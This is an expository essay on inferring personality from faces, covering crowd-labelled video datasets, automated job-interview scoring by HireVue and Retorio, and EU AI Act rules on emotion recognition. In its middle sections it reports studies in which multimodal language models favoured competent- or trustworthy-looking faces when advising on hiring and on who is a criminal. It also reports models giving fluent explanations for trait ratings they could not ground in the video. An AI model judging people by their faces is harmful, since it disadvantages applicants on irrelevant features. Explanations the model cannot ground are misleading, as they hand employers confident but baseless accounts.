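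The ChaLearn labels are meaningful as a record of impressions only if viewers at least partly agree. No two workers had judged the same pair, so Escalante and colleagues tested agreement by showing 100 pairs to 12 new people. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0, where everyone gives the same answer, to 1, where the answers are as divided as possible. Average disagreement was lowest for conscientiousness, at 0.72, and highest for openness, at 0.85. If nobody had answered "don't know", 0.72 would correspond to a split of about 80 to 20. Agreement was better than chance, but on many pairs a sizeable minority disagreed. Averaging over 64 comparisons makes a clip's label much more stable than one person's opinion.

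The psychologist Alexander Todorov and his colleagues have studied this kind of agreement for two decades. Willis and Todorov (2006) found that people form an impression of a stranger's character after seeing the face for a tenth of a second, and that a longer look mainly makes them more confident. Todorov's group also found that candidates who look more competent tend to win elections. Shared impressions can therefore affect people's lives whether or not they are correct.

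There is much less evidence that these impressions are correct. Olivola and Todorov (2010) analysed more than a million guesses that website visitors had made about strangers from their photographs. The visitors would generally have been more accurate if they had ignored the photographs and relied on how common each characteristic was. In *Four dimensions characterize attributions from faces*, Lin, Keles and Adolphs (2021) had people rate 100 faces on 100 trait words. They describe such judgements as readily made but often inaccurate. In the trust game described earlier, students could not tell from neutral photographs who would return the money.

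Other studies have found some accuracy. Naumann, Vazire and colleagues (2009) compared strangers' impressions of people in full-body photographs with how those people and their friends described them. When everyone took the same pose with a neutral expression, strangers were accurate about extraversion and self-esteem, but not about most other traits. When people posed as they liked, strangers were accurate about nearly all the traits tested. Clothing, posture and smiles were among the useful cues, which supports the idea that personality shows in how people present themselves rather than in their bone structure.

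The survey *First Impressions* (2018) calls the evidence for validity "inconclusive", which seems fair. Validity probably depends on the trait and on how much control the person has over the picture. In the meta-analysis that the Kachur team cited, correlations between strangers' ratings and self-reports ranged from −.01 to .29 across traits.

These figures also suggest how well a ChaLearn model might predict someone's questionnaire answers. If the model is related to the answers only through the impression it has learned, then

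*r*(model, self-report) = *r*(model, impression) × *r*(impression, self-report)

This gives .67 × .29 ≈ .19 for the most visible trait and about zero for the least visible. The model might do better if it detected signs of personality that strangers overlook, but training it to match strangers' impressions does not reward it for detecting them.

Nobody can check predictions on the ChaLearn clips against the speakers' self-reported traits, because the speakers did not fill in a questionnaire. *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* (2022) partly addresses this by evaluating the same models on both ChaLearn and UDIVA, a collection with self-reported traits. It also cautions that such short clips may not reliably indicate lasting traits.

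### How a smile changes the score

Suppose one of the YouTube speakers laughs at a question in one clip and complains about a parking fine in the next. The workers judged each clip separately, so they might well have found her friendlier in the first. Both labels could accurately record the impression she made, but her extraversion did not change between clips, so two different labels can't both measure it accurately.

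According to research cited by Pérez Principi and colleagues, emotional expression is the main reason the same person makes different impressions of trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness at different times. In one study they describe, the apparent positivity of people's emotions correlated with all of the Big Five traits. In another, networks trained on the ChaLearn clips relied mostly on the mouth, eyes, eyebrows and nose.

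Averaging many clips of the same person would reduce the effect of a passing smile, but not of a mouth that turns down at rest. Someone with such a mouth would get a stable but misleading score.

Pérez Principi and colleagues found that their model did best when it used estimates of the speaker's age, attractiveness and facial expression as well as the images and sound. Those attributes influence the workers' impressions, so it makes sense to use them to predict those impressions, but a model that does so can gain accuracy by reproducing a prejudice.

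The organisers were aware of this danger. Escalante and colleagues write that such research should help to explain why "the biased human assessor denied the job interview", not lead to systems that reject people because of their faces. However, the system that scored best in 2017 produced written reasons for its decisions, and in one example it recommended against interviewing a woman because of her low apparent agreeableness and extraversion. An employer could easily take that as a finding about her personality.

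### How language models judge faces

A general-purpose language model has learned from text and images produced by people who judge faces, though it has not been trained specifically to match the ChaLearn workers' judgments. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) found human-like impressions of faces in CLIP, a family of models that link pictures with text. For most attributes, the resemblance was strongest in the models trained on the largest dataset.

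In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) tested four newer models in 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. Most of the experiments used computer-generated faces from earlier research. The creators of these faces had identified which features of shape and texture make people look competent or trustworthy, then strengthened or weakened those features in a set of base faces. The models had to choose between two versions of the same face that differed by 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations on these features. The researchers varied the order of the faces so that a tendency to pick the first one would not affect the results.

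GPT-4o chose the face that people would be expected to choose in 88% of trials about competence and 73% of trials about trustworthiness. Lehr and colleagues also report these results as odds ratios relative to guessing (expected choices divided by unexpected ones), which were 7.2 for competence and 2.7 for trustworthiness. GPT-4o made the expected choice more often when the faces differed more. For trustworthiness, the rate rose from 53% for the most similar pairs to 68% and then 97%.

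The same features affected judgements with serious consequences. When the researchers asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme, GPT-4o picked the less trustworthy-looking one 69% of the time (an odds ratio of 2.2). This rose to 91% for the pairs that differed most. The researchers had chosen these questions from a larger pool after removing those that GPT-4o would not answer.

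They then asked for advice on whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to invest in and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The table shows how often each model chose the more competent-looking face, both when judging competence and when giving this advice:

| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, most similar pairs | Advice, all pairs | Advice, most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
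| GPT-4o | 88% | 70% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 84% | 97% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% | 87% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 79% | 89% | 69% |

GPT-5 followed the face most closely when giving advice, with an odds ratio of about 33. The companies have since released newer models, but the three more recent models in the table all gave more biased advice than GPT-4o, so there is little reason to assume the problem will disappear as models improve.

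This is strong evidence of bias. The two faces in each pair differed only in the features the creators had changed, so those features must have caused the preference. The study of MBA graduates could not isolate a cause, because their photographs differed in many other ways.

The size of the bias in practice is less clear. The models received only two faces and had to choose between them, with instructions to rely on instinct if unsure. A recruiter would normally also supply a CV, which might reduce the effect of the face. Lehr and colleagues recommend testing other prompts and more realistic settings, and suggest keeping facial images out of high-stakes decisions made with AI.

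The researchers report that the bias may be greater than in people. From earlier human ratings of the same faces, they estimate that people would choose the expected face as more competent about 63% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. On a nine-point scale, the changed features accounted for 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but less than 4% in people's. However, the human ratings came from many people with different tastes, while GPT-4o's came from one model asked the same question 50 times. Some of the difference may therefore reflect greater consistency rather than stronger prejudice, as the researchers acknowledge. Consistency can still do harm, because an applicant who makes a bad impression on one recruiter might impress the next, but the same model will probably give the same answer every time.

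One experiment used photographs of ten rhesus monkeys, five of which people had rated as nice and five as mean. GPT-4o judged the nice-looking monkey more trustworthy in 66% of 150 trials. Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has learned a general link between facial features and character. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from human faces, because the 150 trials reused the same ten photographs. If GPT-4o had ranked the monkeys by something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the picture, it would have agreed with people this often about a quarter of the time.

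None of the experiments measured whether the models' judgements were accurate. The people in the pictures do not exist, so they have no record of competence or crimes to check the answers against. Lehr and colleagues call the judgements errors on the basis of earlier research with real people. If looking competent were at all related to being competent, a model that preferred competent-looking faces could in principle do slightly better than chance with real applicants, but its near-certainty would still be unjustified.

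### Correct ratings without the evidence

*Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 multimodal language models on 1,104 of the ChaLearn clips, which show real people. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that gives the right rating has detected the behaviour that supports it. They converted the labels into five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and asked each model to rate the speaker's Big Five traits and explain its ratings. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about the clips, such as when a facial expression changed or which trait a gesture supported.

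Kang and colleagues counted a clip as correctly rated if the model got at least three of the five traits right. They called a correct rating ungrounded if the model then got fewer than half of the questions about that clip right. On average across the models, 51% of correct ratings were ungrounded. The share ranged from 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88% for GPT-4o-mini, and averaged about 15% for the three leading commercial models.

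The researchers call this share the "prejudice rate", which fits if the models were judging by superficial features such as a smile. But a model can also be right by defaulting to "medium". In the benchmark's labels, 47.5% of the trait levels are "medium", so a program that always gave that answer would get that share right. Eight of the 27 models did worse than this, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 64%. If the traits varied independently, always answering "medium" would count as a correct rating for about 45% of the clips. Some of the ungrounded ratings are probably guesses of this kind.

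The 51% also depends on how hard the questions were. Each clip had about five, and a model that usually answers two thirds of them correctly would, by chance, get fewer than half right on about a fifth of five-question clips. Some questions gave only the coordinates of a small region of the picture and asked what was happening there. A model might detect a smile but fail such a question. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the rate may partly reflect how they designed the questions. It would help to know how often the models' wrong ratings were ungrounded. If that share were also close to 51%, the figure would mostly reflect the difficulty of the questions.

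The study does show that a model's agreement with the labels is poor evidence that it has understood a person's behaviour. If an applicant asked why a model had rated them as disorganised, it might produce a fluent explanation even if it could not identify what they had done in the video.

A grounded rating may still be wrong about the person, because the labels are the Mechanical Turk workers' impressions. A language model was given each label and wrote an analysis connecting it to the speaker's behaviour, and the questions were based on these analyses. In one example, the answer marked correct gives leaning in with wide eyes and raised brows as evidence of high agreeableness. Human reviewers checked the behaviour and the questions, but nobody tested whether people who lean in like this are more agreeable.

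## Facial scoring in job interviews

Companies that sell automated interviews record applicants answering set questions, and some have scored the recordings partly from the face. Most of these systems also analyse words and voice. In the largest published studies, the scores matched other people's impressions of the applicant much better than they matched the applicant's own questionnaire answers. HireVue, a leading vendor, found that facial analysis added very little to its analysis of the words, and removed facial analysis from its new assessments in 2020.

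### Two studies of recorded interviews

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, trained and tested models on mock interviews with 1,073 people: 324 online workers and two groups of students, of 432 and 317. SIOP summarised this study in its brief for employers. Each group answered different questions. Some of the online workers described their dream job and a setback, for example, while one group of students described times they had shown leadership or worked well in a team. Most participants also filled in a Big Five questionnaire.

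The "interviewers" in this study were students who never met the participants. After an hour or two of training, they watched the recordings and rated each person on a ten-item personality scale. Software then measured each participant's words and phrases, vocal pitch, loudness and speed, and head position. It also recorded the strength and variability of 19 action units. The researchers avoided emotion labels such as "happy" because, as Barrett's review argued, the meaning of an expression depends on its context.

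For each group and each trait, the researchers trained one model to predict the raters' scores and another to predict the questionnaire scores. They tested the models on held-out people from the same group, then on the other two groups. Each participant's whole interview counted as a single example, so no model could succeed by recognising a face from training, as may have happened in the Suen study.

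The models trained on questionnaires had an average correlation of .12 with the questionnaire scores of held-out people, and only .07 in the other groups. The models trained on raters' scores did much better, averaging .40 and .37. They lost little accuracy when both the people and the questions changed, a harder test than most of the systems described so far have passed.

Hickman and colleagues aimed for their models to agree with the raters as closely as the raters agreed with one another. In the first group, agreement between two raters scoring the same person averaged .46. Comparing the models with that figure favors the models, because the researchers tested them against the average of several raters, which contains less noise than one rater's scores. One rater would be expected to correlate at about .58 with the average of three others. The extraversion models reached that level, but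 most models did not.

The results varied greatly by trait. This table covers the models trained on raters' scores. The two middle columns use data from another 99 students, who did the same interview twice, usually a week or two apart.

| Trait | Correlation with raters, held-out people | Same model, two interviews | Different models, two interviews | Share of model weight on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
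| Extraversion | .65 | .70 | .66 | 34% |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .65 | .53 | 54% |
| Openness | .35 | .52 | .31 | 87% |
| Agreeableness | .34 | .43 | .19 | 87% |
| Emotional stability | .27 | .23 | .05 | 80% |

The figure of .05 for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, means that models built the same way from different groups gave almost unrelated scores. If commercial products behaved like this, one employer's software could rate an applicant as calm while another's rated the same person as anxious.

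Koutsoumpis and colleagues had more success predicting questionnaire scores. In *Beyond traditional interviews*, their algorithm explained 12% of the variation in self-reported extraversion and conscientiousness (a correlation of about .35), 32% of the variation in observers' reports of the same traits, and 44% in ratings of interview performance. The researchers had written the interview questions to bring out these two traits, and accuracy was higher when the question suited the trait. But all 710 people did the same mock interview, and the Hickman results suggest that the match with self-reports may not hold with different questions.

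Both studies found that a computer can predict observers' impressions of an interviewee, but it is less clear that those impressions were accurate. In the Hickman study, raters' scores for conscientiousness had an average correlation of only .09 with participants' own questionnaire answers. A model whose scores correlated at .45 with the raters' scores would therefore be expected to correlate with the questionnaire at only about .45 × .09 = .04.

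The researchers suggest that other people may judge our conscientiousness better than we do, because we like to think well of ourselves. School records allow a partial check. In the two student groups, self-reported conscientiousness correlated with high-school grades at .22 and .25, while the models' conscientiousness scores correlated with them at .09 to .21. The models' correlations with college grades were between −.05 and .11. At least by this measure, the computer scores were no better than the questionnaire they were supposed to improve on.

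The models' conscientiousness scores also correlated with scores on a college admissions test (.09 to .22), although conscientiousness measured by questionnaire was not clearly related to the test scores. All three models gave higher conscientiousness scores to people who talked for longer and used longer words, so the models may have been measuring verbal ability as well as conscientiousness.

### What the face adds to the words

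Facial movement and head position received 28% of the weight in the extraversion models and 9% in the conscientiousness models. For the other three traits, face and voice together received between 13% and 20%. In all three groups, people whose smiles varied more in strength got higher extraversion scores. Stretching slightly parted lips sideways lowered the score for emotional stability. The lip stretch, action unit 20, also seemed to separate liars from truth-tellers in the game-show study.

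These shares show how much the models used the face, which is different from how much it improved them. If people who smile more also say friendlier things, a model can spread its weight over both signs even though either would do. Suppose that a score from words has a correlation of *r*(w) with job performance, a score from the face has a correlation of *r*(f), and the two scores correlate with each other at *r*(wf). The best weighted combination of them then has a correlation *R* with performance, where

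*R*² = (*r*(w)² + *r*(f)² − 2 × *r*(w) × *r*(f) × *r*(wf)) ÷ (1 − *r*(wf)²)

Suppose, as an invented example, that scores from words correlate .30 with the outcome, scores from the face correlate .20, and the two sets of scores correlate .50 with each other. The best weighted combination then has a correlation (*R*) of .306 with the outcome. The face gets a fifth of the total weight, but dropping it would reduce the correlation only to .300.

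An employer deciding whether to analyse faces needs to know how much this improves on a system that uses only words. HireVue eventually published such a figure for its own products.

### How HireVue used the face and why it stopped

Harwell (2019), in *HireVue's AI face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, described a system that ranked applicants by an "employability" score based on their facial movements, word choice and voice. According to the Press Herald version of the article, a standard 30-minute interview produced up to 500,000 data points. The software used facial movements to assess, for instance, how excited an applicant seemed about a task or how they would behave around angry customers. HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, Nathan Mondragon, said that facial action units could make up 29% of a person's score.

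In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. According to EPIC's case page, *In re HireVue*, more than 700 employers used the company's assessments. EPIC called the algorithms secret and unproven, and objected that applicants could not see their scores or how the company had calculated them. It also argued that models based on an employer's current top performers could repeat past bias. For example, if managers had always favoured lively people, a model trained on the employees they favoured would give lively applicants higher scores.

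HireVue also said it did not use facial recognition. EPIC's complaint called this deceptive because the Commission's definition of the term includes software that merely detects the geometry of a face or predicts emotions from it. HireVue's statement would be accurate if "facial recognition" meant only identifying people, but an applicant could easily have concluded from it that the software did not analyze their face.

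HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 but did not announce this until January 2021, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021). In *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021), the company's chief data scientist, wrote that HireVue did so because software had become much better at analysing language and non-verbal data no longer added significant predictive power. Zuloaga also wrote that, for most jobs, visual analysis had a far weaker relation to performance than the other parts of the assessment.

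*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports figures from HireVue. Non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said the small gain "wasn't worth" people's concerns about bias.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 29% that Mondragon had quoted. Part of the difference could arise because a feature's weight is not the same as how much it adds to the prediction, as in the example above. The 29% may also have been a maximum for certain jobs, and the company's language analysis had improved in the meantime. But some applicants may also have lost a job offer because of facial movements that gave the employer almost no useful information.

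HireVue's figures are the most direct evidence available on the commercial value of facial scoring. They come from the company itself, and Kahn does not explain how HireVue calculated "predictive power". HireVue also had some reason to play down a feature it had just dropped. Still, it had sold facial analysis for years, had access to real hiring data, and would have gained by showing that the feature worked.

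The contribution was higher for customer-facing jobs, though still only 4%. The difference makes sense, since a person who smiles warmly at a camera may well smile at customers, and in that case the interview is a small sample of the work. This is the best argument for looking at faces in an interview, because it requires no inference about personality.

HireVue's assessments still used the content of people's answers, which Zuloaga told Kahn was the most important factor. EPIC (2021) complained that the company would also keep analysing speech, intonation and behaviour, with similar risks of discrimination. WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) also reported that the assessments still used intonation and behaviour. The company's announcements referred to new assessments, so they do not show when employers stopped using older ones that included facial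 analysis.

### What HireVue's audits could check

HireVue released the results of an outside audit along with its announcement. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) examined one ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. It concluded that HireVue's products "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" but recommended further work on accents. According to Kahn, minority applicants were also more likely to give very short answers, which were difficult for the software to score and went to human reviewers more often.

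The four-fifths rule, which ORCAA (2021) explains, is a standard check in such audits. Under this rule, a group has suffered an adverse impact if its selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. For example, if 50% of men and 38% of women pass, the ratio is 0.76 and the assessment fails.

Passing shows only that the groups have similar results. An assessment that gave every applicant a random score would pass, given enough applicants. To apply the rule, employers also need to know which group each person belongs to. ORCAA notes that application forms often don't ask about disability, religion or national origin, so HireVue lacked the data to compare results for those groups.

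A second audit, by Landers Workforce Science, covered the psychology behind the assessments. HireVue (2021) quotes the conclusion that the audit "exposed no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach". HireVue commissioned both audits, which doesn't make them wrong, but it had already dropped facial analysis from new assessments when it published them, so they can't be used to defend that feature.

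### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

Retorio, a start-up in Munich, sold software that derived a Big Five profile from an applicant's video. In 2021, journalists at the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR) tested whether irrelevant changes would affect the profile. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that an actress's conscientiousness score fell when she put on glasses. A headscarf greatly lowered her neuroticism score, and other changes of clothes and hair also produced very different results.

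The journalists tested the effect of the background on a different person, an Asian man. The software rated him as much more conscientious and much less neurotic with a bookshelf or a picture behind him than in front of a plain wall. When they darkened a video of a Black woman, the software rated her as less agreeable and more neurotic. Changes to the sound had little effect.

A handful of performers is too few to show how often such changes would alter a hiring decision, and the actress may not have given exactly the same performance in every outfit. The woman's words and expressions were the same in the darkened video as in the original, so neither her performance nor her personality can explain the change in her score.

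Retorio replied, "Just like in a normal job interview, these factors are taken into account". Recruiters probably do take them into account, and a bookshelf may be a weak sign that someone likes to read. But the company also advertised a profile that describes people "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity", and a score that changes with a headscarf or the brightness of someone's skin does not seem to meet that description. An applicant who knew that a bookshelf affects the score could also easily add one to the background.

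In a press article copied on downes.ca, a customer named Gray, who used Retorio to select job candidates, acknowledged the controversy but thought the bigger question was whether people judge character better or worse than the software. The BR test does not answer that question, because the journalists didn't show the same videos to recruiters.

Backgrounds may also affect human reviewers. Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues point out in *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews* that people often record these interviews at home, where their surroundings can reveal personal or legally protected characteristics, and that technical problems can distort what they say. This gives an applicant with a private, well-lit study an advantage over one who shares a bedroom.

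### From a trait to job performance

Even an honest measure of personality has to predict something that an employer cares about. The best result in the Kachur study was a correlation of .36 between the facial score and self-reported conscientiousness, for men. Conscientiousness in turn predicts job performance, but only weakly. A 2022 review of selection methods by the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues puts that correlation at about .19. If the facial score is related to performance only because it partly measures conscientiousness, then

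*r*(score, performance) = .36 × .19 ≈ .07

The score would account for about 0.5% of the variation in performance. The higher-scoring of two candidates would be the better performer about 52% of the time, according to the arcsine formula used earlier for pairs of photographs.

Other methods predict job performance considerably better. In structured interviews, applicants all answer the same job-related questions and trained interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. The Sackett review found that these interviews correlate with performance at about .42, the highest of the methods it compares. The figure for automated interviews comes from *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, which HireVue's Mondragon co-wrote. Those assessments score job skills rather than personality inferred from the face.

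| Method | Correlation with job performance | Better of two candidates identified |
|---|---|---|
| Facial score, through conscientiousness alone | .07 | 52% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .19 | 56% |
| Automated interview, scored for job skills | .24 | 58% |
| Structured interview | .42 | 64% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a correction for errors in supervisors' performance ratings raises the Sackett figures. The gap between the first row and the last is still very large. If a firm hired the top tenth of a large pool by facial score, its recruits would perform about 0.12 standard deviations better than average. With structured interviews, the gain would be about 0.74 standard deviations.

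If a facial score costs almost nothing, 0.12 standard deviations may be worth having for a firm that would otherwise choose at random. But a questionnaire is also cheap, and it measures the trait directly. The usual argument for measuring behaviour instead is that applicants can exaggerate on questionnaires. To match the questionnaire, though, the facial score would have to lose much less of its accuracy in real hiring than the questionnaire does.

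The vendor would also struggle to prove that the benefit existed. It would need performance records for roughly 1,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .07 at the usual level of statistical significance. Few employers hire that many people for the same job. In a study of 200 recruits, the margin of error would be about .14, twice the size of the effect.

The calculation does not apply to a system trained directly on job performance, such as HireVue's. It can use any sign that predicts success, whether or not that sign reflects a trait. Hickman and colleagues warn that a model trained this way will learn any bias in the performance records, such as a supervisor's prejudice. HireVue's finding that the face added so little also comes from this kind of system.

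### What changes in a real hiring process

The participants in the Hickman study had little to gain by deceiving anyone, since the students took part for course credit and the online workers for a dollar or two. Many of the students treated the interview as practice for a real one, and some recorded an answer three times or more. But a person who needs the job has a much stronger reason to find out what the software scores highly.

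The models gave higher extraversion scores to applicants who said more, spoke loudly and quickly, and smiled on and off. An applicant could learn this list quickly. The scores would become much less informative if everyone followed it, and applicants with good advice would gain at the expense of the others if only some did. Hickman and colleagues say it is unknown whether people can improve their scores on such assessments by faking. They recommend testing this with people who are trying to make a good impression and with inputs designed to fool the software.

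Applicants also tend to resemble one another more than volunteers do. Disorganised people may be less likely to finish an application or to pass an earlier round. If the spread of conscientiousness among applicants is a fraction *u* of its spread among volunteers, a correlation of *r* falls to

*r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

With a spread 30% narrower (*u* = 0.7), a correlation of .36 falls to about .26, even if the software works exactly as well as before, because there are fewer real differences for it to find.

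Poor recordings are also a bigger problem for employers than for researchers. Hickman and colleagues excluded 90 of about 1,165 interviews because of technical problems such as missing sound or a poor picture. Researchers can do this without harming anyone, but an employer would have to reject these applicants, interview them again or score them from bad data. Hickman and colleagues also warn that face-analysis software tends to be less accurate for people with darker skin, because less light reflects into the camera.

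Disability could affect the scores more directly. Parkinson's disease can make the face less mobile, and a stroke can leave one side of it partly paralysed. A system that treats a varied smile as a sign of extraversion would give such applicants lower scores because of their symptoms. Hickman and colleagues advise employers to ask vendors how they will assess disabled applicants. Employers often lack data on disability, as ORCAA found, so a vendor may never discover that its software disadvantages these applicants.

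People also differ in how much they smile at strangers, partly because of where they grew up. The Hickman models were trained mainly on students at one American university. The study does not show whether a reserved manner means the same thing in an applicant from a country where people smile less in formal situations.

Asynchronous video interviews may put some people off. In *Understanding Applicants' Reactions to Asynchronous Video Interviews Through Self-reports and Nonverbal Cues* (2020), Muralidhar, Kleinlogel and colleagues concluded that applicants who find these interviews creepy might be unfairly penalised. Zuloaga told Kahn that some groups may be less comfortable than others with a machine assessing them, and that this could have introduced a hidden selection bias into all of HireVue's data. People who give up halfway get no score, so comparing pass rates among those who finish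 would miss them.

### Whether human interviewers are any better

Defenders of automated interviews point out that people are poor interviewers. Hickman and colleagues cite a study in which an organisation interviewed 2,060 people twice, a year apart. The two sets of scores correlated at only .26 to .35, depending on the type of interview. Scores from Hickman and colleagues' own models correlated at about .50 on average, but over a couple of weeks rather than a year, which accounts for some of the advantage.

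Human interviewers also react to things that have nothing to do with the applicant. Jonas Radbruch and Amelie Schiprowski analysed a large number of real hiring and admission interviews and found that the previous candidate strongly influenced how interviewers judged the next one (ECONtribute, *How objective are job interviews?*, 2024). Software that scores each recording separately would not have this bias. In Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants*, Hickman describes automated interviews as a potentially objective and consistent method.

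Kahn goes further and suggests that the alternative to such technology is "hiring nihilism", the writer Malcolm Gladwell's view that all hiring is essentially arbitrary. The evidence on structured interviews contradicts this. Their correlation of .42 with job performance leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained, but it is about six times the estimate for the facial score. An employer worried about inconsistent interviewers can give them fixed questions and a marking scheme.

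The defence is stronger for automated scoring in general than for facial scoring. A program that reads only transcripts is as consistent as one that scores faces, is equally unaffected by the previous candidate and costs about as little to run. It may have other biases, for example against certain accents if the transcription is poor, but a headscarf cannot affect its scores. To justify using the face, a vendor would have to show that facial analysis improves on such a program, and the best available figures put the improvement close to zero.

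Training on human ratings also preserves any prejudice that most of the raters share, as with the ChaLearn labels. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that their algorithm often amplified gender differences, in favour of women. Replacing a panel of interviewers with a model trained on their judgements could therefore make hiring less fair, even if it also made it more consistent.

### Who still analyses faces

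No public register lists which hiring products use facial analysis in 2026. HireVue has said that it stopped using facial analysis, and hoped its decision would become an industry standard. Hickman and colleagues named HireVue, MyInterview and Yobs as vendors that assessed personality, but a personality score can come from words or voice alone.

Retorio lists pre-screening applicants among its product's uses in an undated description, along with internal assessments and training in skills such as talking to clients. Training is a less risky use because a misleading score there wastes some of a person's practice rather than losing them a job. The description does not show how many employers now use the product to screen applicants, or how much the current version relies on the face. Legal limits on inferring emotions at work have also given vendors a reason to change what they sell.

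Research has continued. *Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability* (2026) cites a 2026 competition to assess "true personality traits" and cognitive ability from recorded interviews. *EMMR* (August 2026), a study of personality assessment, argues that methods based on transcripts often overlook facial and vocal nuances. This is expected, since transcripts record only words, but those nuances are useful to an employer only if they improve predictions for new applicants.

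Some prototypes rely on even weaker labels than the commercial systems did. *AI Augmented Recruitment Interviews* describes software that reconstructs a face in three dimensions and tracks its muscle activity through an ordinary camera. Its developers tested it on 75 people in recruitment-like scenarios and compared the results with one expert's ratings.

Employers may no longer need a specialist vendor to score applicants' faces. A recruiter can give interview recordings to a general-purpose multimodal language model and ask which applicant seems more dependable. Experiments by Lehr and colleagues suggest that facial features could influence the answer even if nobody asked the model to consider them. A company could therefore end up using facial scoring without buying it, and without the validation study that a specialist vendor might be expected to provide.

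## How European and US law treats these inferences

In the European Union, an employer may not use software that analyses an applicant's face and reports that they seem excited about the job. Software that analyses the same face and reports that they are extraverted is probably legal, but will be subject to heavy legal duties from December 2027. In the United States, a federal statute and a broader Massachusetts one ban lie detectors in hiring, while Illinois relies mainly on notice and consent.

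### What the EU AI Act says

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) bans a short list of practices and allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses if companies meet duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. One of the bans, Article 5(1)(f), covers the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases the ban partly on science. It says that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and criticises the systems' "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues reached similar conclusions in their review of facial expressions. The recital also gives reasons that do not depend on accuracy, including intrusiveness and the imbalance of power in the workplace.

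Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system more broadly, as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data such as facial images. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A broadcaster could therefore count its newsreaders' smiles, but could not use them to monitor how happy the newsreaders are.

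Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including emotion recognition where it is legal, systems that evaluate job candidates, and "polygraphs or similar tools" used by or for law enforcement and migration authorities.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the bans, but they do not bind the courts. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines apply the emotion ban to recruitment and probation, so it covers job applicants even though they do not yet have a workplace. A second set of guidelines, on high-risk uses, was still a draft in May 2026.

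The Act treats three typical uses of facial inference as follows:

| Use | Status | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detector in a job interview | Banned if it infers fear or another emotion; otherwise high-risk | Whether the ban also covers inferring an intention to deceive |
| Personality score from a candidate's photograph | High-risk | Whether a trait close to emotion, such as neuroticism, could fall under the ban |
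| Lie detector at a border | High-risk | Whether other EU and national laws allow its use |

### A lie detector in a job interview

Some lie detectors rely on signs of fear, as in the game-show study described earlier. An employer who used such a detector on applicants would be inferring an emotion, which the Act bans. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that "fear may serve as a proxy for lie detection".

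The law is less clear about a program such as Silent Talker, which goes directly from facial movements to a verdict of "deceptive". Lying is not an emotion, though it might count as an intention, and the ban mentions only emotions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* therefore concludes that the ban is narrower than the definition in Article 3(39). It wrongly adds that Recital 44 does not mention intentions either. The recital refers to "emotions or intentions" when it describes the risk of discrimination. But the conclusion may still be right, because the sentence of the recital that calls for the ban refers only to detecting people's emotional state. The law firm Freshfields, however, summarises the Commission's 2025 guidelines as covering emotion "(or intention)".

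A vendor could also cite the 2026 draft, which says that polygraphs and similar tools have a different purpose from emotion recognition because they infer deception rather than states such as sadness or anger. No known court ruling addresses this point.

If the ban does not apply, the system is still high-risk because it evaluates candidates. The entries for polygraphs would not cover it, since they concern public authorities. Oddly, software that is illegal when its developer says it detects liars' fear may be legal if the developer doesn't explain why facial movements should reveal lies.

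### A personality score from a photograph

A personality trait is neither an emotion nor an intention, so the emotion ban probably does not cover scores like those the Kachur networks produce. But the European Commission warns vendors against evading the rules by calling an emotion, such as anger, an "attitude". A neuroticism score is the most doubtful case because neuroticism is partly a tendency to feel anxious.

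Article 5(1)(g) also bans systems that use biometric data to infer individuals' race, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation or certain other characteristics, but personality is not among them. An employer could not use the political or sexual-orientation classifiers described earlier on applicants, however accurate they were.

However, a personality score used in hiring is high-risk. According to the draft guidelines, a system counts as evaluating candidates if it appreciably influences the decision, even when a recruiter makes the final choice. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, and scoring personality is clearly profiling.

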